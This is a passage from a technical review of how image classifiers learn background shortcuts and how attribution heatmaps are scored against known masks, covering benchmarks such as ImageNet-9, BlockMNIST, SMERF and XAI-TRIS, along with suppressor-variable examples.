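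The square is useful for testing attribution maps because the maker knows which 16 pixels contain the shortcut. If the network depends on the square, a correct map should mark it. A network could recognize a CIFAR-10 photograph from any distinctive part, and the maker doesn't know which.

In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) instead insert a white 4 by 4 square at a different position for each class. In a second design, they change the brightness of one region according to the class. They test each network on images with and without the shortcut and take the difference in accuracy.

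They compared three kinds of network on four datasets. Convolutional networks depended least on the position of the square. Multilayer perceptrons, which connect every pixel to every unit and have no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, depended on it more. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare the patches with one another, depended on it most. A higher learning rate, meaning larger adjustments at each training step, also increased the dependence.

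These results come from a two-page abstract that shows the accuracy differences only in charts and contradicts itself on one point. According to its summary, the transformers that most neglect the image are those without positional encodings, the added signals that indicate where each patch lies, but according to the main text and conclusion, they are the ones with positional encodings. The second version makes more sense, since a position shortcut should be harder to learn without information about position.

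Removing the square is also a different test from giving it the wrong value. The training set has no images without a square, so part of the fall in accuracy may come from unfamiliar input, as with unseen backgrounds. The random shades of Decoy MNIST are closer to reassigned backgrounds, because the test images still contain a familiar kind of square.

Suhail and colleagues also reconstructed typical training images from the trained networks. The reconstructions from transformers showed almost nothing but the square, while those from convolutional networks kept some features of the original pictures. This difference agrees with the accuracy results, although the comparison is by eye.

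### The same tests on photographs

Photographs already have backgrounds, so researchers have to separate the objects from the backgrounds in existing images. The best-known attempt is ImageNet-9, from *Noise or Signal*. It groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, and provides variants in which the object or the background has changed. Most variants were made by separating the object with GrabCut, an algorithm that estimates an object's outline. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs of the nine classes. Guessing would give 11.1%.

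| Variant | Object | Background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | Cut out and pasted | From another image of the same class | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | Cut out and pasted | From an image of a random class | 75.6% |
| Mixed-Next | Cut out and pasted | From an image of the next class in the list | 71.2% |
| Only-FG | Cut out | Black | 84.1% |
| No-FG | Black, with its outline intact | Unchanged | 55.8% |
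| Only-BG-B | Covered by a black rectangle | Unchanged | 34.0% |
| Only-BG-T | Covered by a strip of background, repeated | Unchanged | 43.6% |

The background gap is the accuracy on Mixed-Same minus the accuracy on Mixed-Rand, here 14.3 points. Comparing Mixed-Rand with the original photographs would give a difference of 20.7 points, but cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, which can also cause errors. Both mixed variants have these flaws, so their effects largely cancel in the gap. This matters for other background-swapping experiments, such as the one in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026). There, an unmodified network classified 57.23% of ImageNet photographs correctly after a random background swap, and it mistook a jaybird on a beach for a sea lion. That percentage combines the effect of the new scenery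 with any damage from the editing.

Backgrounds alone contain a good deal of information about the class. Networks trained only on background images classified about 40% to 50% of test images correctly. This shows what a network could learn from backgrounds, but the gap is better evidence of whether an ordinary network does learn it. The gap was 13 to 22 points for networks trained on the nine classes and 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet. The researchers examined whether ImageNet's narrower classes or its size explained the difference, but neither accounted for much of it.

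The paper's most quoted result is that, for 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network answer with the background's class. This is a worst-case figure and a poor guide to how often an arbitrary background swap would mislead the network. The most misleading insect background misled it on 52% of objects that were not insects, but most backgrounds did so far less often.

The researchers also report that a network trained on the original images needed the background for about 35% of test images, meaning that it classified the full photograph correctly but failed when a random background was swapped in. This figure probably overstates the problem. Some of those failures must be due to the editing, because the same network's accuracy fell from 86.0% on the original images to 73.8% on Mixed-Same, where the background still came from the right class.

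ImageNet-9 also includes the photographic equivalent of changing q. Training on Mixed-Rand, where the background no longer predicts the class, raised accuracy on Mixed-Rand test images from 53.6% to 71.5% and lowered accuracy on the original photographs from 86.0% to 73.2%. The retrained network scored only about 15% on backgrounds alone. As expected, the retrained network's attribution maps marked more of the object than the ordinary network's did in the two examples the paper prints, but two images are very little evidence.

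All these measurements were made in 2020, on networks of that time. More accurate networks were better at classifying backgrounds alone and also less easily misled by a wrong background. Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, found the same pattern in 32 networks, the largest trained on up to a billion images. A network's ability to recognize a background is therefore a poor measure of how much a wrong background will mislead it.

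The problem persists in specialized fields. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) examines networks that identify military and civilian vehicles in radar images. On an older collection, MSTAR, a network reached 73.3% accuracy, about seven times chance, when given only a 16-pixel frame around the edge of the image. On a newer one, ATRNet-STAR, accuracy from the background alone was 75.6% for scenes that also appeared in training and 6.9% for new scenes. Removing the background from images of new scenes raised accuracy by 8 points, to 30.8%. The network had learned what particular places looked like, much as LeNet had learned the pictures when each digit was paired with only a few from CIFAR-10.

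Sometimes the background is legitimate evidence. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) studies a network that recognizes human actions in video. When the researchers gave the network only the segmented person, its background bias decreased, but its accuracy on a standard set of videos dropped sharply, because the setting often helps to identify the action. Attention to the background is an error only if the task excludes the background or if the link between background and label won't hold where people use the model. The maker of a digit dataset decides whether each of these conditions applies.

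### Removing an object leaves its outline

Measuring what a network gets from the background requires hiding the object, but the hidden area can reveal what was there. The ResNet-50 above scored 55.8% when the object was black with its outline intact and 34.0% when a black rectangle covered it. The outline may not explain the whole difference, because the rectangle also hides some scenery. Neither score measures the background alone, since even a rectangle shows the object's size. *Noise or Signal* tested a network trained only on objects against black, which had no scenery to learn from, and it still classified about 23% of background-only images correctly. The radar study made a similar check by giving a network only the position of the vehicle's mask, and found 5.2% accuracy where chance was 2.5%.

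Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?*, measured how much the outline matters in identifying individual jaguars, a task where it should be irrelevant. Conservationists tell jaguars apart by their coat patterns, and the researchers tested whether networks do the same. They scored each search by how highly it ranked other photographs of the same animal, then divided the score for backgrounds alone by the score for the jaguar alone. A ratio above 1 means the network matches animals better by their surroundings than by their coats.

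There are two kinds of background image. In one, the jaguar's pixels are set to black, which leaves a jaguar-shaped hole that shows the animal's pose and how the photographer framed it. In the other, an image generator fills the jaguar's region with plausible content, a technique called inpainting. The prompt specified jungle vegetation and no animals.

The choice between a hole and inpainting changed the conclusion for several networks. For C-RADIO-v4, a general-purpose image network, the ratio was 1.22 with the hole and 0.78 with inpainting. Of the 102 models tested, 12 had a ratio of at least 1 with the hole, but only 3 did with inpainting. The order of the models barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.964 between the two ratios. A visible hole is therefore less of a problem when comparing models than when estimating how much any one model depends on the background. However, the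 correlation may overstate the agreement, because both ratios divide by the same score for the jaguar alone.

Inpainting has its own risk, because a generator that has learned where insects usually sit might fill a gap on a flower with another insect. *Noise or Signal* avoided learned inpainting for this reason. The jaguar study's prompt reduces this risk, and the researchers generated three fillings per image to see whether the result depended on a particular one. Even with both precautions, the filled area could still contain traces of the animal's size or position.

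A digit's outline is enough to identify it, so setting the pixels of a 4 to black doesn't remove the 4. It produces the same kind of image that Hidayat used as a normal training example. Experimenters can instead test the network on the original backgrounds, which they still have from before the digits were added. This measures how well the network can predict the label from the background, without leaving a hole or requiring inpainting.

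### Background information at the object's location

The second trap is that a heatmap can be brightest on the digit even if the feature there mostly responds to the picture behind it. This can happen with Grad-CAM, which builds its maps from features deep in a convolutional network. Each layer combines neighbouring values from the layer before, so a deep feature summarizes an area much wider than its own position. In LeNet, a value in the second convolutional layer depends on a 14 by 14 region of the 32 by 32 image. A three-pixel-wide stroke running straight through this region covers only 42 of its 196 pixels.

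*Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this in segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. One of its datasets adapts Waterbirds, in which land birds and water birds are pasted onto land or water scenes. In the balanced version, each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water. In the correlated version, 95% of the training birds appear in the matching scene. All networks are tested on the same balanced images.

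The researchers averaged a network's internal features over only the bird's pixels, then used a linear probe to predict the surrounding scene from the average. When the network had been trained on images whose backgrounds were correlated with their labels, a few components of these features were enough to predict whether the bird was on land or water. The effect was in the same direction but weaker in a second dataset, which showed cats and dogs indoors and outdoors.

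A probe shows only that the information is present, so the networks' mistakes matter too. With one standard network and objective, the share of bird pixels labeled as the wrong type of bird rose from 5.7% after balanced training to 12.6% after correlated training. The share that the network missed altogether rose only from 2.6% to 4.0%, so checking only the bird's outline would have missed most of the increase in errors. The results for cats and dogs were less consistent, with confusion between the animals increasing in six of the eight combinations of network and training method and decreasing in two.

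To test whether the scene was misleading the networks at prediction time, the researchers replaced it with a flat average colour. Networks trained on correlated data still tended to confuse the types of bird more often than networks trained on balanced data. The correlation had apparently also affected how they processed the bird itself. Limiting a model's input to the object therefore doesn't undo what it learned from the background.

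The researchers also tried the reverse, filling in the bird and keeping the scene. The networks still located the bird well, with an overlap of at least about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers concluded that the background alone is enough to find it. But a flat, bird-shaped patch is easy to find, so the networks more likely relied on its outline.

A network can thus depend on the background even when its heatmap highlights the digit, especially if the map comes from a late layer. Swapping backgrounds is a better check. An experimenter can keep the digit fixed and replace its background once with another picture from the same class's pool and once with a picture from a different class's pool. Both swaps change the picture behind the digit, but only the second changes the class associated with it. If the second swap changes the network's answer much more often over many digits,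 the network is using the link between background and class, regardless of where its heatmaps fall.

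## Scoring heatmaps when the relevant pixels are known

Swapping backgrounds can show that a network depends on the background, but not whether a heatmap reveals this dependence. To test that, an experimenter scores the heatmap against the ground-truth mask. Three simple scores are common.

Write a_i for the map's value at pixel i and M for the set of pixels in the mask. The mask share is the part of the total attribution that falls inside the mask:

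share = (sum of |a_i| over pixels in M) / (sum of |a_i| over all pixels)

Because of the absolute values, evidence against a class counts as much as evidence for it. Precision among the top k pixels ignores the size of the values and uses only their order:

precision at k = (number of the k highest pixels that lie in M) / k

The pointing game uses only the heatmap's highest-valued pixel. An image is a hit if that pixel lies in the mask, and the score is the proportion of images that are hits.

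Suppose a 4 by 4 image has a "1" in its second column, and an attribution method gives the pixels these absolute values:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Row 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The values add up to 20, and those in the mask (the second column) add up to 10, so the mask share is 0.5. The four highest values are 6, 4, 3 and 2. All except the 6 lie in the mask, so the precision at k = 4 is 0.75. The map counts as a miss in the pointing game because its highest value, the 6, lies outside the mask.

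The mask covers 4 of the 16 pixels. On average, a map of random values would put a quarter of its attribution and a quarter of its top pixels in the mask, and it would score a hit a quarter of the time. The chance level for all three scores is the fraction of the image that the mask covers. A share of 0.5 is twice chance here but would be fifty times chance for a mask that covers 1% of the image, so scores from datasets with different mask sizes can't be compared directly.

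If the digit is always in the middle, a map that marks the middle of every image will beat random values without any information about the network. Scoring each map against the masks of other images would reveal this. The problem is worse on plain MNIST, where gradient times input gets a perfect mask share even for an untrained network if black is coded as 0.

### BlockMNIST

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) places a second object that a heatmap could wrongly highlight next to the digit, instead of a picture behind it. Each image in the paper's BlockMNIST dataset consists of two 28 by 28 blocks, one above the other. The signal block contains an MNIST 0 or 1, which determines the label. The null block always contains a square patch with diagonal lines, which has edges, as a digit does, but no information about the class. The signal block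 is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

The researchers trained a convolutional network (ResNet-18) and a multilayer perceptron. They trained each in two ways. Standard training uses the unchanged images. Adversarial training changes each image slightly, within a fixed limit, in the way that most increases the network's error, then trains the network to classify the changed image correctly. All the networks reached 99.99% test accuracy, and almost none of their predictions changed when the researchers set the whole null block to zero.

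Shah and colleagues then ranked the pixels of each image by the size of the plain gradient. The gradient highlighted both blocks in the standard networks but only the digit in the adversarially trained ones. They also computed the fraction of the top k pixels that fell in the null block, which is 1 minus the precision at k if the whole signal block is the mask. A random ranking would give about 50%, since each block is half the image. The paper gives the fractions only as curves, but for both architectures they were clearly higher after standard training than after adversarial training. The pattern was the same with other pairs of digits (2 and 4, 3 and 7) and with all ten.

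In a variant called BlockMNIST-Top, the digit is always at the top and the null block at the bottom. Here the gradients of standard networks highlighted the digit and mostly left out the null block. The null block was the same as before, so its lines and edges can't be the only reason the gradients highlighted it before. The difference is that no digit ever appears at the bottom, and the networks had learned to detect digits only at the top. They classified 100% of the ordinary test images correctly, but only about 55% when the digit was at the bottom, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

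Shah and colleagues infer that standard networks have "feature leakage", meaning that the gradient for one image also marks places where the informative feature appears in other images. They tested another possible cause, traces of the random initial weights, and found no support for it. Gradients before and after training were uncorrelated, and those after training were at least ten times as large.

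A simplified dataset from the paper shows how leakage can arise. Each "image" is a row of ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, matching the label, and the other nine are 0. A classifier can get every label right by adding up the first five numbers. The derivative of that sum with respect to each of the five is 1, whichever of them carries the label in a given image. If the mask covers only the number that carries the label, the gradient's mask share is 0.2, compared with 0.1 by chance.

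The researchers prove a related result for networks with one hidden layer of unlimited width. Among the classifiers that separate the two classes by the largest possible margin, at least one has a gradient that is equally large everywhere the signal could appear and zero everywhere else. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find this classifier. But in their experiments, standard networks with 10,000 hidden units gave equal weight to all five numbers, while adversarially trained ones highlighted the correct one.

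The gradient in this example is correct, since changing any of the first five numbers would change the output, but it is a mistake to read it as a list of what the network used in this image. Shah and colleagues accept that the effect seems natural in hindsight, but point out that people usually want heatmaps to show what was relevant in a given image.

Multiplying the gradient by the input would remove the leakage here, because the other numbers are all zero. But in BlockMNIST the null block isn't empty, and five other methods also highlighted it, including integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and occlusion. Occlusion covers small parts of the image and records how much the class score changes. If covering part of the null block changes the score, the network responds to the block, though not enough to change its answer. Some of what the paper counts as leakage may therefore be correct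 attribution.

### Shapes on crowded scenes and on textures

The shapes on *Where's Waldo?* scenes put the distracting content back behind the object. Domeniconi and colleagues ran ten attribution methods on four highly accurate networks. They compared each map with the true mask by cosine similarity:

similarity = (sum of a_i over M) / (√(sum of a_i² over all pixels) × √(number of pixels in M))

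The maps are scaled to run from 0 to 1. The baseline for this score is a map with the same value everywhere, which scores the square root of the fraction of the image that the mask covers. That is 0.1 for a mask covering 1% of the image and 0.5 for the 4 by 4 example above. The heatmap in that example scores 0.60, so it looks less impressive by this measure than by its mask share.

The researchers mainly used the dataset to evaluate other scores, the ones that need no mask and that people therefore use on photographs. They calculated how closely each of these scores tracked the cosine similarity:

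- Average Drop shows the network only the highlighted part of the image and measures how far the class probability falls. It had the lowest correlation of all, although it is widely used.
- ROAD alters pixels in order of their attribution, once from the highest down and once from the lowest up, and compares the effects on the network's confidence. It did better.
- ARCC, which the researchers propose, combines ROAD with a penalty for highlighting too much and a check that the map stays similar when the rest of the image is hidden. It had the highest correlation.

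ARCC and ROAD did about equally well on FunnyBirds, an existing set of synthetic birds with removable parts. This comparison is probably fairer than the one on the Waldo dataset, because the researchers designed both that dataset and ARCC.

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, varied the link between object and background. They placed geometric shapes or pictures of dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. In the balanced version, every combination of object, background and colour appears equally often, while in the imbalanced version, certain objects appear more often on certain backgrounds. They generated 3,000 images of each kind, kept a tenth for testing, and trained a convolutional network with about 1 million parameters and a vision transformer with about 2 million. Each result is an average over five training runs. The table shows the mask share for three methods. One of them,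 DeepLIFT, attributes the difference between the network's outputs for the image and for a baseline to individual pixels.

| | Convolutional, balanced | Convolutional, imbalanced | Transformer, balanced | Transformer, imbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.944 | 0.522 | 0.708 | 0.575 |
| Gradient times input | 0.955 | 0.497 | 0.708 | 0.575 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.949 | 0.531 | 0.675 | 0.491 |
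| Test accuracy | 86.2% | 92.5% | 81.8% | 95.8% |

For the convolutional network, the mask share fell from about 0.95 to about 0.5 when the background became informative, as expected if the network had started to use the background. The three methods barely differ on this network. On balanced images their scores are within 0.011 of each other, while the standard deviation between runs is over 0.04. The test therefore separates networks with different training data much better than it ranks these methods. On imbalanced images the standard deviation was above 0.2, so some runs probably relied on the background far more than others.

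The mask also includes a border around each object, 3 pixels wide by default, so that a method isn't penalized for marking the outer side of an edge. The border raises the chance level considerably for small objects. For example, it expands the mask of a 10 by 10 square from 100 pixels to 256. The results table doesn't list the chance level, so a share of 0.5 is hard to judge.

The transformer's share of about 0.7 on balanced images has several possible explanations. Lee and colleagues suggest that transformers can draw on any part of the image because they have no built-in preference for nearby pixels. If so, the heatmaps may correctly show that the network used the background. But the methods may also work less well on transformers. Neither the accuracy of about 82% nor the mask shows which explanation is correct.

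### A network need not use the intended pixels

The same doubt applies to every score in this family, because a network can be perfectly accurate without using all the pixels the mask marks. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two images, one per class, each with one object in the centre and another at the edge. The network classified both images correctly. When shown the objects separately, it still recognized the ones at the edge but did no better than chance on the ones in the centre. A score based on a mask of both objects would have penalized a heatmap for correctly leaving out the centre.

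Even a network trained on thousands of digits, rather than two, could learn to tell a 3 from an 8 by the left side alone. A correct heatmap would then mark only part of the digit. Its mask share, precision at small k and pointing-game result could all still be perfect. Only its recall, the fraction of the mask that the map covers, would be low.

If the network uses the background, a correct heatmap can lose points on all these scores. High accuracy on new, randomly chosen backgrounds, as in the Waldo dataset, is good evidence against a shortcut. But the network may still use background pixels in some other way, for example as suppressor variables, which don't predict the label by themselves but help to cancel noise.

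One reply is to check what the network uses before scoring any heatmaps, as Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) do in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* with a benchmark called SMERF. Its images are black, 64 by 64 pixels, with up to three white objects in random positions: a letter (A or B), a 10 by 10 box and a 4 by 4 box. Any of the objects can be absent, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. They choose a rule, such as "the label is 1 if both boxes are present and 0 otherwise", train a network on images labeled by that rule, and test it on new images of every combination. Because many combinations differ in only one object, a network that is almost always right on all of them must base its answers on the objects in the rule and not on the others.

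This approach follows the same logic as changing a digit's background while keeping the digit. It identifies which objects matter, but not which pixels within them. Also, when the network answers 0 because a box is missing, there is no object to mark.

Kim and colleagues use the mask share and count a heatmap as successful if more than half of the attribution falls on the relevant objects. The larger box covers 2.4% of the image, so this threshold is about 20 times the share expected by chance. When the rule involved a single object, most methods passed on average, but the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image) did not. All methods gave the relevant object a smaller share when an irrelevant object was also present, even though the rule was the same.

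Rules that involved several objects caused more failures. Under one of them, the network has to use the larger box if the smaller box is present, and the letter if it isn't. The researchers tested five such rules on images with both relevant and irrelevant objects. Under one rule, only one method passed for every combination, and under the other four, none did. Integrated gradients, among the best methods overall, highlighted nearly every object under every rule, so a user could not have worked out the rule from its maps.

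Adversarial training improved the plain gradient and SmoothGrad under single-object rules, consistent with the BlockMNIST results, but all methods still did worse under the more complex rules.

Another reply is to avoid training altogether. In AttributionLab, Zhang and colleagues set the network's weights by hand, so that they know its computation exactly. In their main test, each image has patches of several colours on a uniform dark background, and the network has to name the colour that covers the most pixels. The network is built from the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0:

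step(x, i) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

For whole numbers, step(x, i) is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Subtracting step(x, N) from step(x, N − 1) therefore gives 1 only if x equals N. The network does this for the red, green and blue values of each pixel, adds the three results and subtracts 2, which leaves 1 only if all three values match the target colour. Later layers count the matching pixels. Each pixel in a patch adds one to a count, so the patch pixels all matter equally and background pixels don't matter.

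Tests with known relevant pixels showed that small choices in an attribution method made a large difference. Integrated gradients was much more precise when its baseline was the true background colour, (20, 20, 20), than when it was black, although the two colours are hard to tell apart by eye. DeepSHAP, a relative of DeepLIFT, found the relevant pixels but often confused evidence for a class with evidence against it, an error that a mask share based on absolute values would not have detected.

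The researchers also used AttributionLab to evaluate scores that need no mask. They ranked the attribution methods by agreement with the known answer, ranked them again by each of these scores, and calculated the rank correlation between the two rankings. They did this with two versions of the network, one that ignores colours it wasn't designed for and one that reacts to them unpredictably, as a trained network might to unfamiliar input.

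| Score without a mask | Ignores unfamiliar colours | Reacts unpredictably |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion (restores the highest-ranked pixels first) | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion (removes the highest-ranked pixels first) | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N (changes random sets of pixels) | 0.81 | 0.65 |

In the second version, the ranking by insertion was almost unrelated to the correct ranking. This strongly supports using masks where they are available, despite the objection above.

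However, a hand-built network can itself cause failures. The colour detector responds only to values within one unit of its target, which is probably much more abrupt than what a network would learn from data. XAI-Units allows a rough check, because Lee and colleagues both hand-built and trained networks for its tasks on tables of numbers. In a task where some inputs cancel others, integrated gradients had a mean squared error of 0.175 on the hand-built networks and 0.060 on the trained ones. In most other tasks, the methods did worse on the trained networks, possibly because these had not learned the task perfectly. Hand-built networks are useful for finding faults, but not for estimating how often they occur in practice. For digits on added backgrounds, the SMERF approach seems more suitable, since the aim is to explain a trained network and the experimenter can generate as many controlled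 images as needed.

### Whether the results hold on photographs

Even if a score correctly ranks methods on a network trained on toy images, the best method there may not be the best on photographs. There is little evidence on this, since none of the studies in this section ranks the same methods by the same mask-based score on both digits and ordinary photographs.

*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) comes closest to testing whether rankings of attribution methods carry over from digits to photographs. It benchmarks many combinations of methods, datasets, networks and scoring procedures, and reports that rankings can differ greatly when the dataset, network or scoring procedure changes. Rankings were very consistent only between different stages of the same training run. A ranking from digits is therefore unlikely to carry over unchanged to photographs,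 but a ranking from one set of photographs also seems unlikely to carry over unchanged to another.

A method's score can depend heavily on the network. In the Waldo paper, Domeniconi and colleagues also applied their ten methods to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and scored them with ARCC. DeepLIFT came first on VGG11, an older convolutional network, with a score of 0.54, and last on Swin-Tiny, a vision transformer, with 0.07. These scores are only as reliable as ARCC, which is partly based on ROAD. According to *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, ROAD was no better than simple baselines across more varied networks and datasets.

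Some broader findings seem to carry over. When Kim and colleagues repeated their tests with photographs of baseball stadiums in place of the black background, rules with several objects were still harder than rules with one. Worst-case scores were lower overall, and every method was now far below the 0.5 threshold even under single-object rules. The researchers suggest treating a score on simple images as a rough upper limit for scores on more realistic ones. But the objects were still white letters and boxes, so the experiment did not test photographic objects.

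Shah and colleagues tested the plain gradient on real photographs without a mask. They trained one new network on images that kept only the pixels with the largest gradients, and another on images that kept only the pixels with the smallest. If gradients mark the informative pixels, the first network should be more accurate. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was less accurate whenever the researchers kept under about 40% of the pixels. With adversarially trained networks, the first network was more accurate, as BlockMNIST would suggest. The gradients of a standard multilayer perceptron, however, did mark informative pixels in photographs of house numbers. The method assumes that the new networks rely on the same features as the original one.

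Researchers can create a known answer within a photograph. For *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), researchers planted artificial changes in photographs of birds, trained a ResNet-34 from scratch, and compared the share of attribution in the altered regions with that of a random map. Researchers can compute the same mask share for digits on added backgrounds. Ranking one set of methods on both kinds of image, with the same network design, would provide much of the missing comparison.

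## Why a correct explanation may mark the background

A mask-based score treats attribution to the background as an error, even though a network may need the background to classify the digit. On many kinds of background, the best possible classifier needs it.

### A background pixel that helps without predicting anything

Consider an image with only two pixels. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The background brightness b comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, whatever the label. The digit pixel x1 contains the label plus the background, and the other pixel contains only the background:

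x1 = y + b

x2 = b

A classifier that uses only x1 does best by predicting +1 when x1 is positive. When y is +1, this is right if b is above −1, which is true about 63% of the time, and the accuracy is the same when y is −1. A classifier that uses only x2 can't do better than guessing. But x1 − x2 equals y exactly, so a classifier that subtracts x2 from x1 is always right, and it has to give the background pixel as much weight as the digit pixel.

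The background pixel here is a suppressor variable, an input that is unrelated to the label on its own but helps a model cancel noise in another input. Once x1 is known, x2 does depend on the label. If x1 is 4, x2 must be 3 when the label is +1 and 5 when it is −1. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) makes this point about a nearly identical example. In photographs, suppressors might be background pixels that carry information about the lighting. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024) suggest in *EXACT* that a model could use such pixels to normalize an image's brightness.

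Neighbouring pixels in real images are similar but not identical. Suppose the background in x2 has the same standard deviation as the background in x1 and a correlation of c with it. The best linear classifier then gives x1 a weight of 1 and x2 a weight of −c. The gradient of a linear classifier is its weights, so if the mask contains only x1, the gradient's mask share is 1/(1 + c).

| Correlation c | Weight on the background pixel | Accuracy of the best classifier | Mask share of the gradient |
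|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 63% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 65% | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | −0.9 | 78% | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | −0.99 | 99% | 0.50 |

As the classifier improves, its heatmap's score gets worse. The top row corresponds to independent noise, where there is nothing to cancel, and the lower rows to smooth or photographic backgrounds.

In this example the background adds to the digit, as it partly does when the digit is transparent. A solid stroke hides the background, so there is no background to subtract, but the surrounding pixels still help to tell a stroke from a bright patch. In MNIST-M the surrounding pixels are necessary, because only they can show where the background is inverted.

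### Tetrominoes on three backgrounds

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, tested how attribution methods deal with suppressors. Their images are 64 by 64 gray pixels and contain tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris. There are four tasks, one linear and three non-linear, each with two classes:

- In the linear task, the image has either a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right. The shape's values add to the background.
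- The multiplicative task has the same shapes in the same places, but they scale the background's values instead of adding to them.
- In the task with translations and rotations, a T or an L appears anywhere in the image, turned by a multiple of 90 degrees.
- In the XOR task, every image has both shapes, and each is either added to the background or subtracted from it. One class has two added or two subtracted shapes, and the other has one of each.

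Each task comes with three backgrounds. White noise is another name for independent noise. The correlated background is the same noise after a blur with a standard deviation of 10 pixels. The third kind consists of ImageNet photographs in grayscale. In all but the multiplicative task, the formula is

image = α × shape + (1 − α) × background

where α sets the strength of the shape. The researchers first scaled the shapes and backgrounds so that each had the same overall magnitude across a dataset of 40,000 images. They then chose α separately for each task and background, looking for values at which average test accuracy was at least 80%. The table gives α and the accuracy of their convolutional network.

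| Task | White noise | Correlated noise | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | α = 0.03, 90.1% | α = 0.02, 99.9% | α = 0.1, 93.9% |
| Multiplicative | α = 0.64, 100.0% | α = 0.04, 98.5% | α = 0.3, 91.3% |
| Translations and rotations | α = 0.575, 100.0% | α = 0.375, 100.0% | α = 0.6, 99.9% |
| XOR | α = 0.1, 100.0% | α = 0.1, 100.0% | α = 0.2, 100.0% |

In the linear task, the shapes were fainter on correlated noise than on white noise, yet the network classified them more accurately. A purely linear model showed the same pattern, with 89.7% accuracy on white noise and 100.0% on correlated noise. Both models probably learned to subtract the brightness that neighbouring pixels share. In the 2007 digit sets, correlation raised the error instead. Those digits varied in shape, whereas each tetromino had a fixed shape and place, so even a linear model could learn what to subtract.

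The researchers compared sixteen attribution methods. Besides integrated gradients, these included LIME, which hides random parts of an image and fits a linear model to the resulting scores, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network layer by layer. They also included four baselines that ignore the network: the Sobel and Laplace edge detectors, random values, and the image's absolute pixel values.

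One of the two scores is precision at k, with k equal to the number of pixels in the mask. The other uses the earth mover's distance, the least movement needed to turn the heatmap into an even spread over the mask:

score = 1 − (average distance moved) / (largest distance between two pixels)

The largest distance in these images is about 89 pixels, so a map whose attribution has to move 9 pixels on average still scores 0.9.

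Clark and colleagues report the explanation scores only in plots. Scores were usually lower on correlated noise than on white noise. On correlated noise, the Laplace filter scored higher than nearly all sixteen methods in the XOR task and in the task with translations and rotations. On ImageNet backgrounds, the multilayer perceptron's maps tended to highlight the background, while the convolutional network's maps did comparatively well in the task with moving shapes.

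The edge detector's success is not so surprising, because the shape's outline is almost the only sharp change in the image, as on a plain MNIST digit. The researchers blurred the correlated background much more than the shapes, whose blur has a standard deviation of only 1.5 pixels. The comparison between backgrounds also isn't perfectly controlled, because α changes along with the correlation in three of the four tasks.

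A later experiment, in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026), better isolates the effect of the correlation. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues applied whitening, a linear transformation that makes pixels uncorrelated and gives them equal variance, to 8 by 8 versions of the images with correlated noise. They trained new models on the transformed images and scored the same sixteen methods. Three kinds of whitening raised the average scores almost to those for images with white noise. Two related techniques helped less, and the gains varied considerably between attribution methods.

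This is good evidence that correlation lowers the scores, but whitening changes what a pixel means. Applied to the two-pixel example, one of the successful kinds, sphering, gives

new x1 = 0.8 × x1 − 0.6 × x2 = 0.8y + 0.2b

new x2 = −0.6 × x1 + 0.87 × x2 = −0.6y + 0.27b

The new background pixel contains the label, so it is no longer a suppressor. The best classifier still uses both pixels, with weights of 0.8 and −0.6. A heatmap of the whitened image therefore can't show which of the original pixels the classifier needed.

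### Watermarks and lightness

If methods mark suppressors because networks use them, their heatmaps should change when a network learns to use different pixels. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this on 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs by adding a translucent, light-coloured logo as a watermark. They made three training sets:

- In the confounded set, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats have the watermark, so it is a shortcut.
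- In the balanced set, half the images of each class have it. It says nothing about the class but may act as a suppressor where it covers an animal.
- In the third set, no image has it.

Networks trained on the confounded set learned to rely on the watermark. Their AUROC, the probability that a network ranks a random image of one class above a random image of the other, was 0.92 on similar test images but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. Networks trained on the balanced set scored about 0.89 on all three kinds of test images.

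For each heatmap, the researchers computed the relative importance of the watermarked area:

relative importance = (average |a_i| over the watermark's pixels) / (average |a_i| over all pixels)

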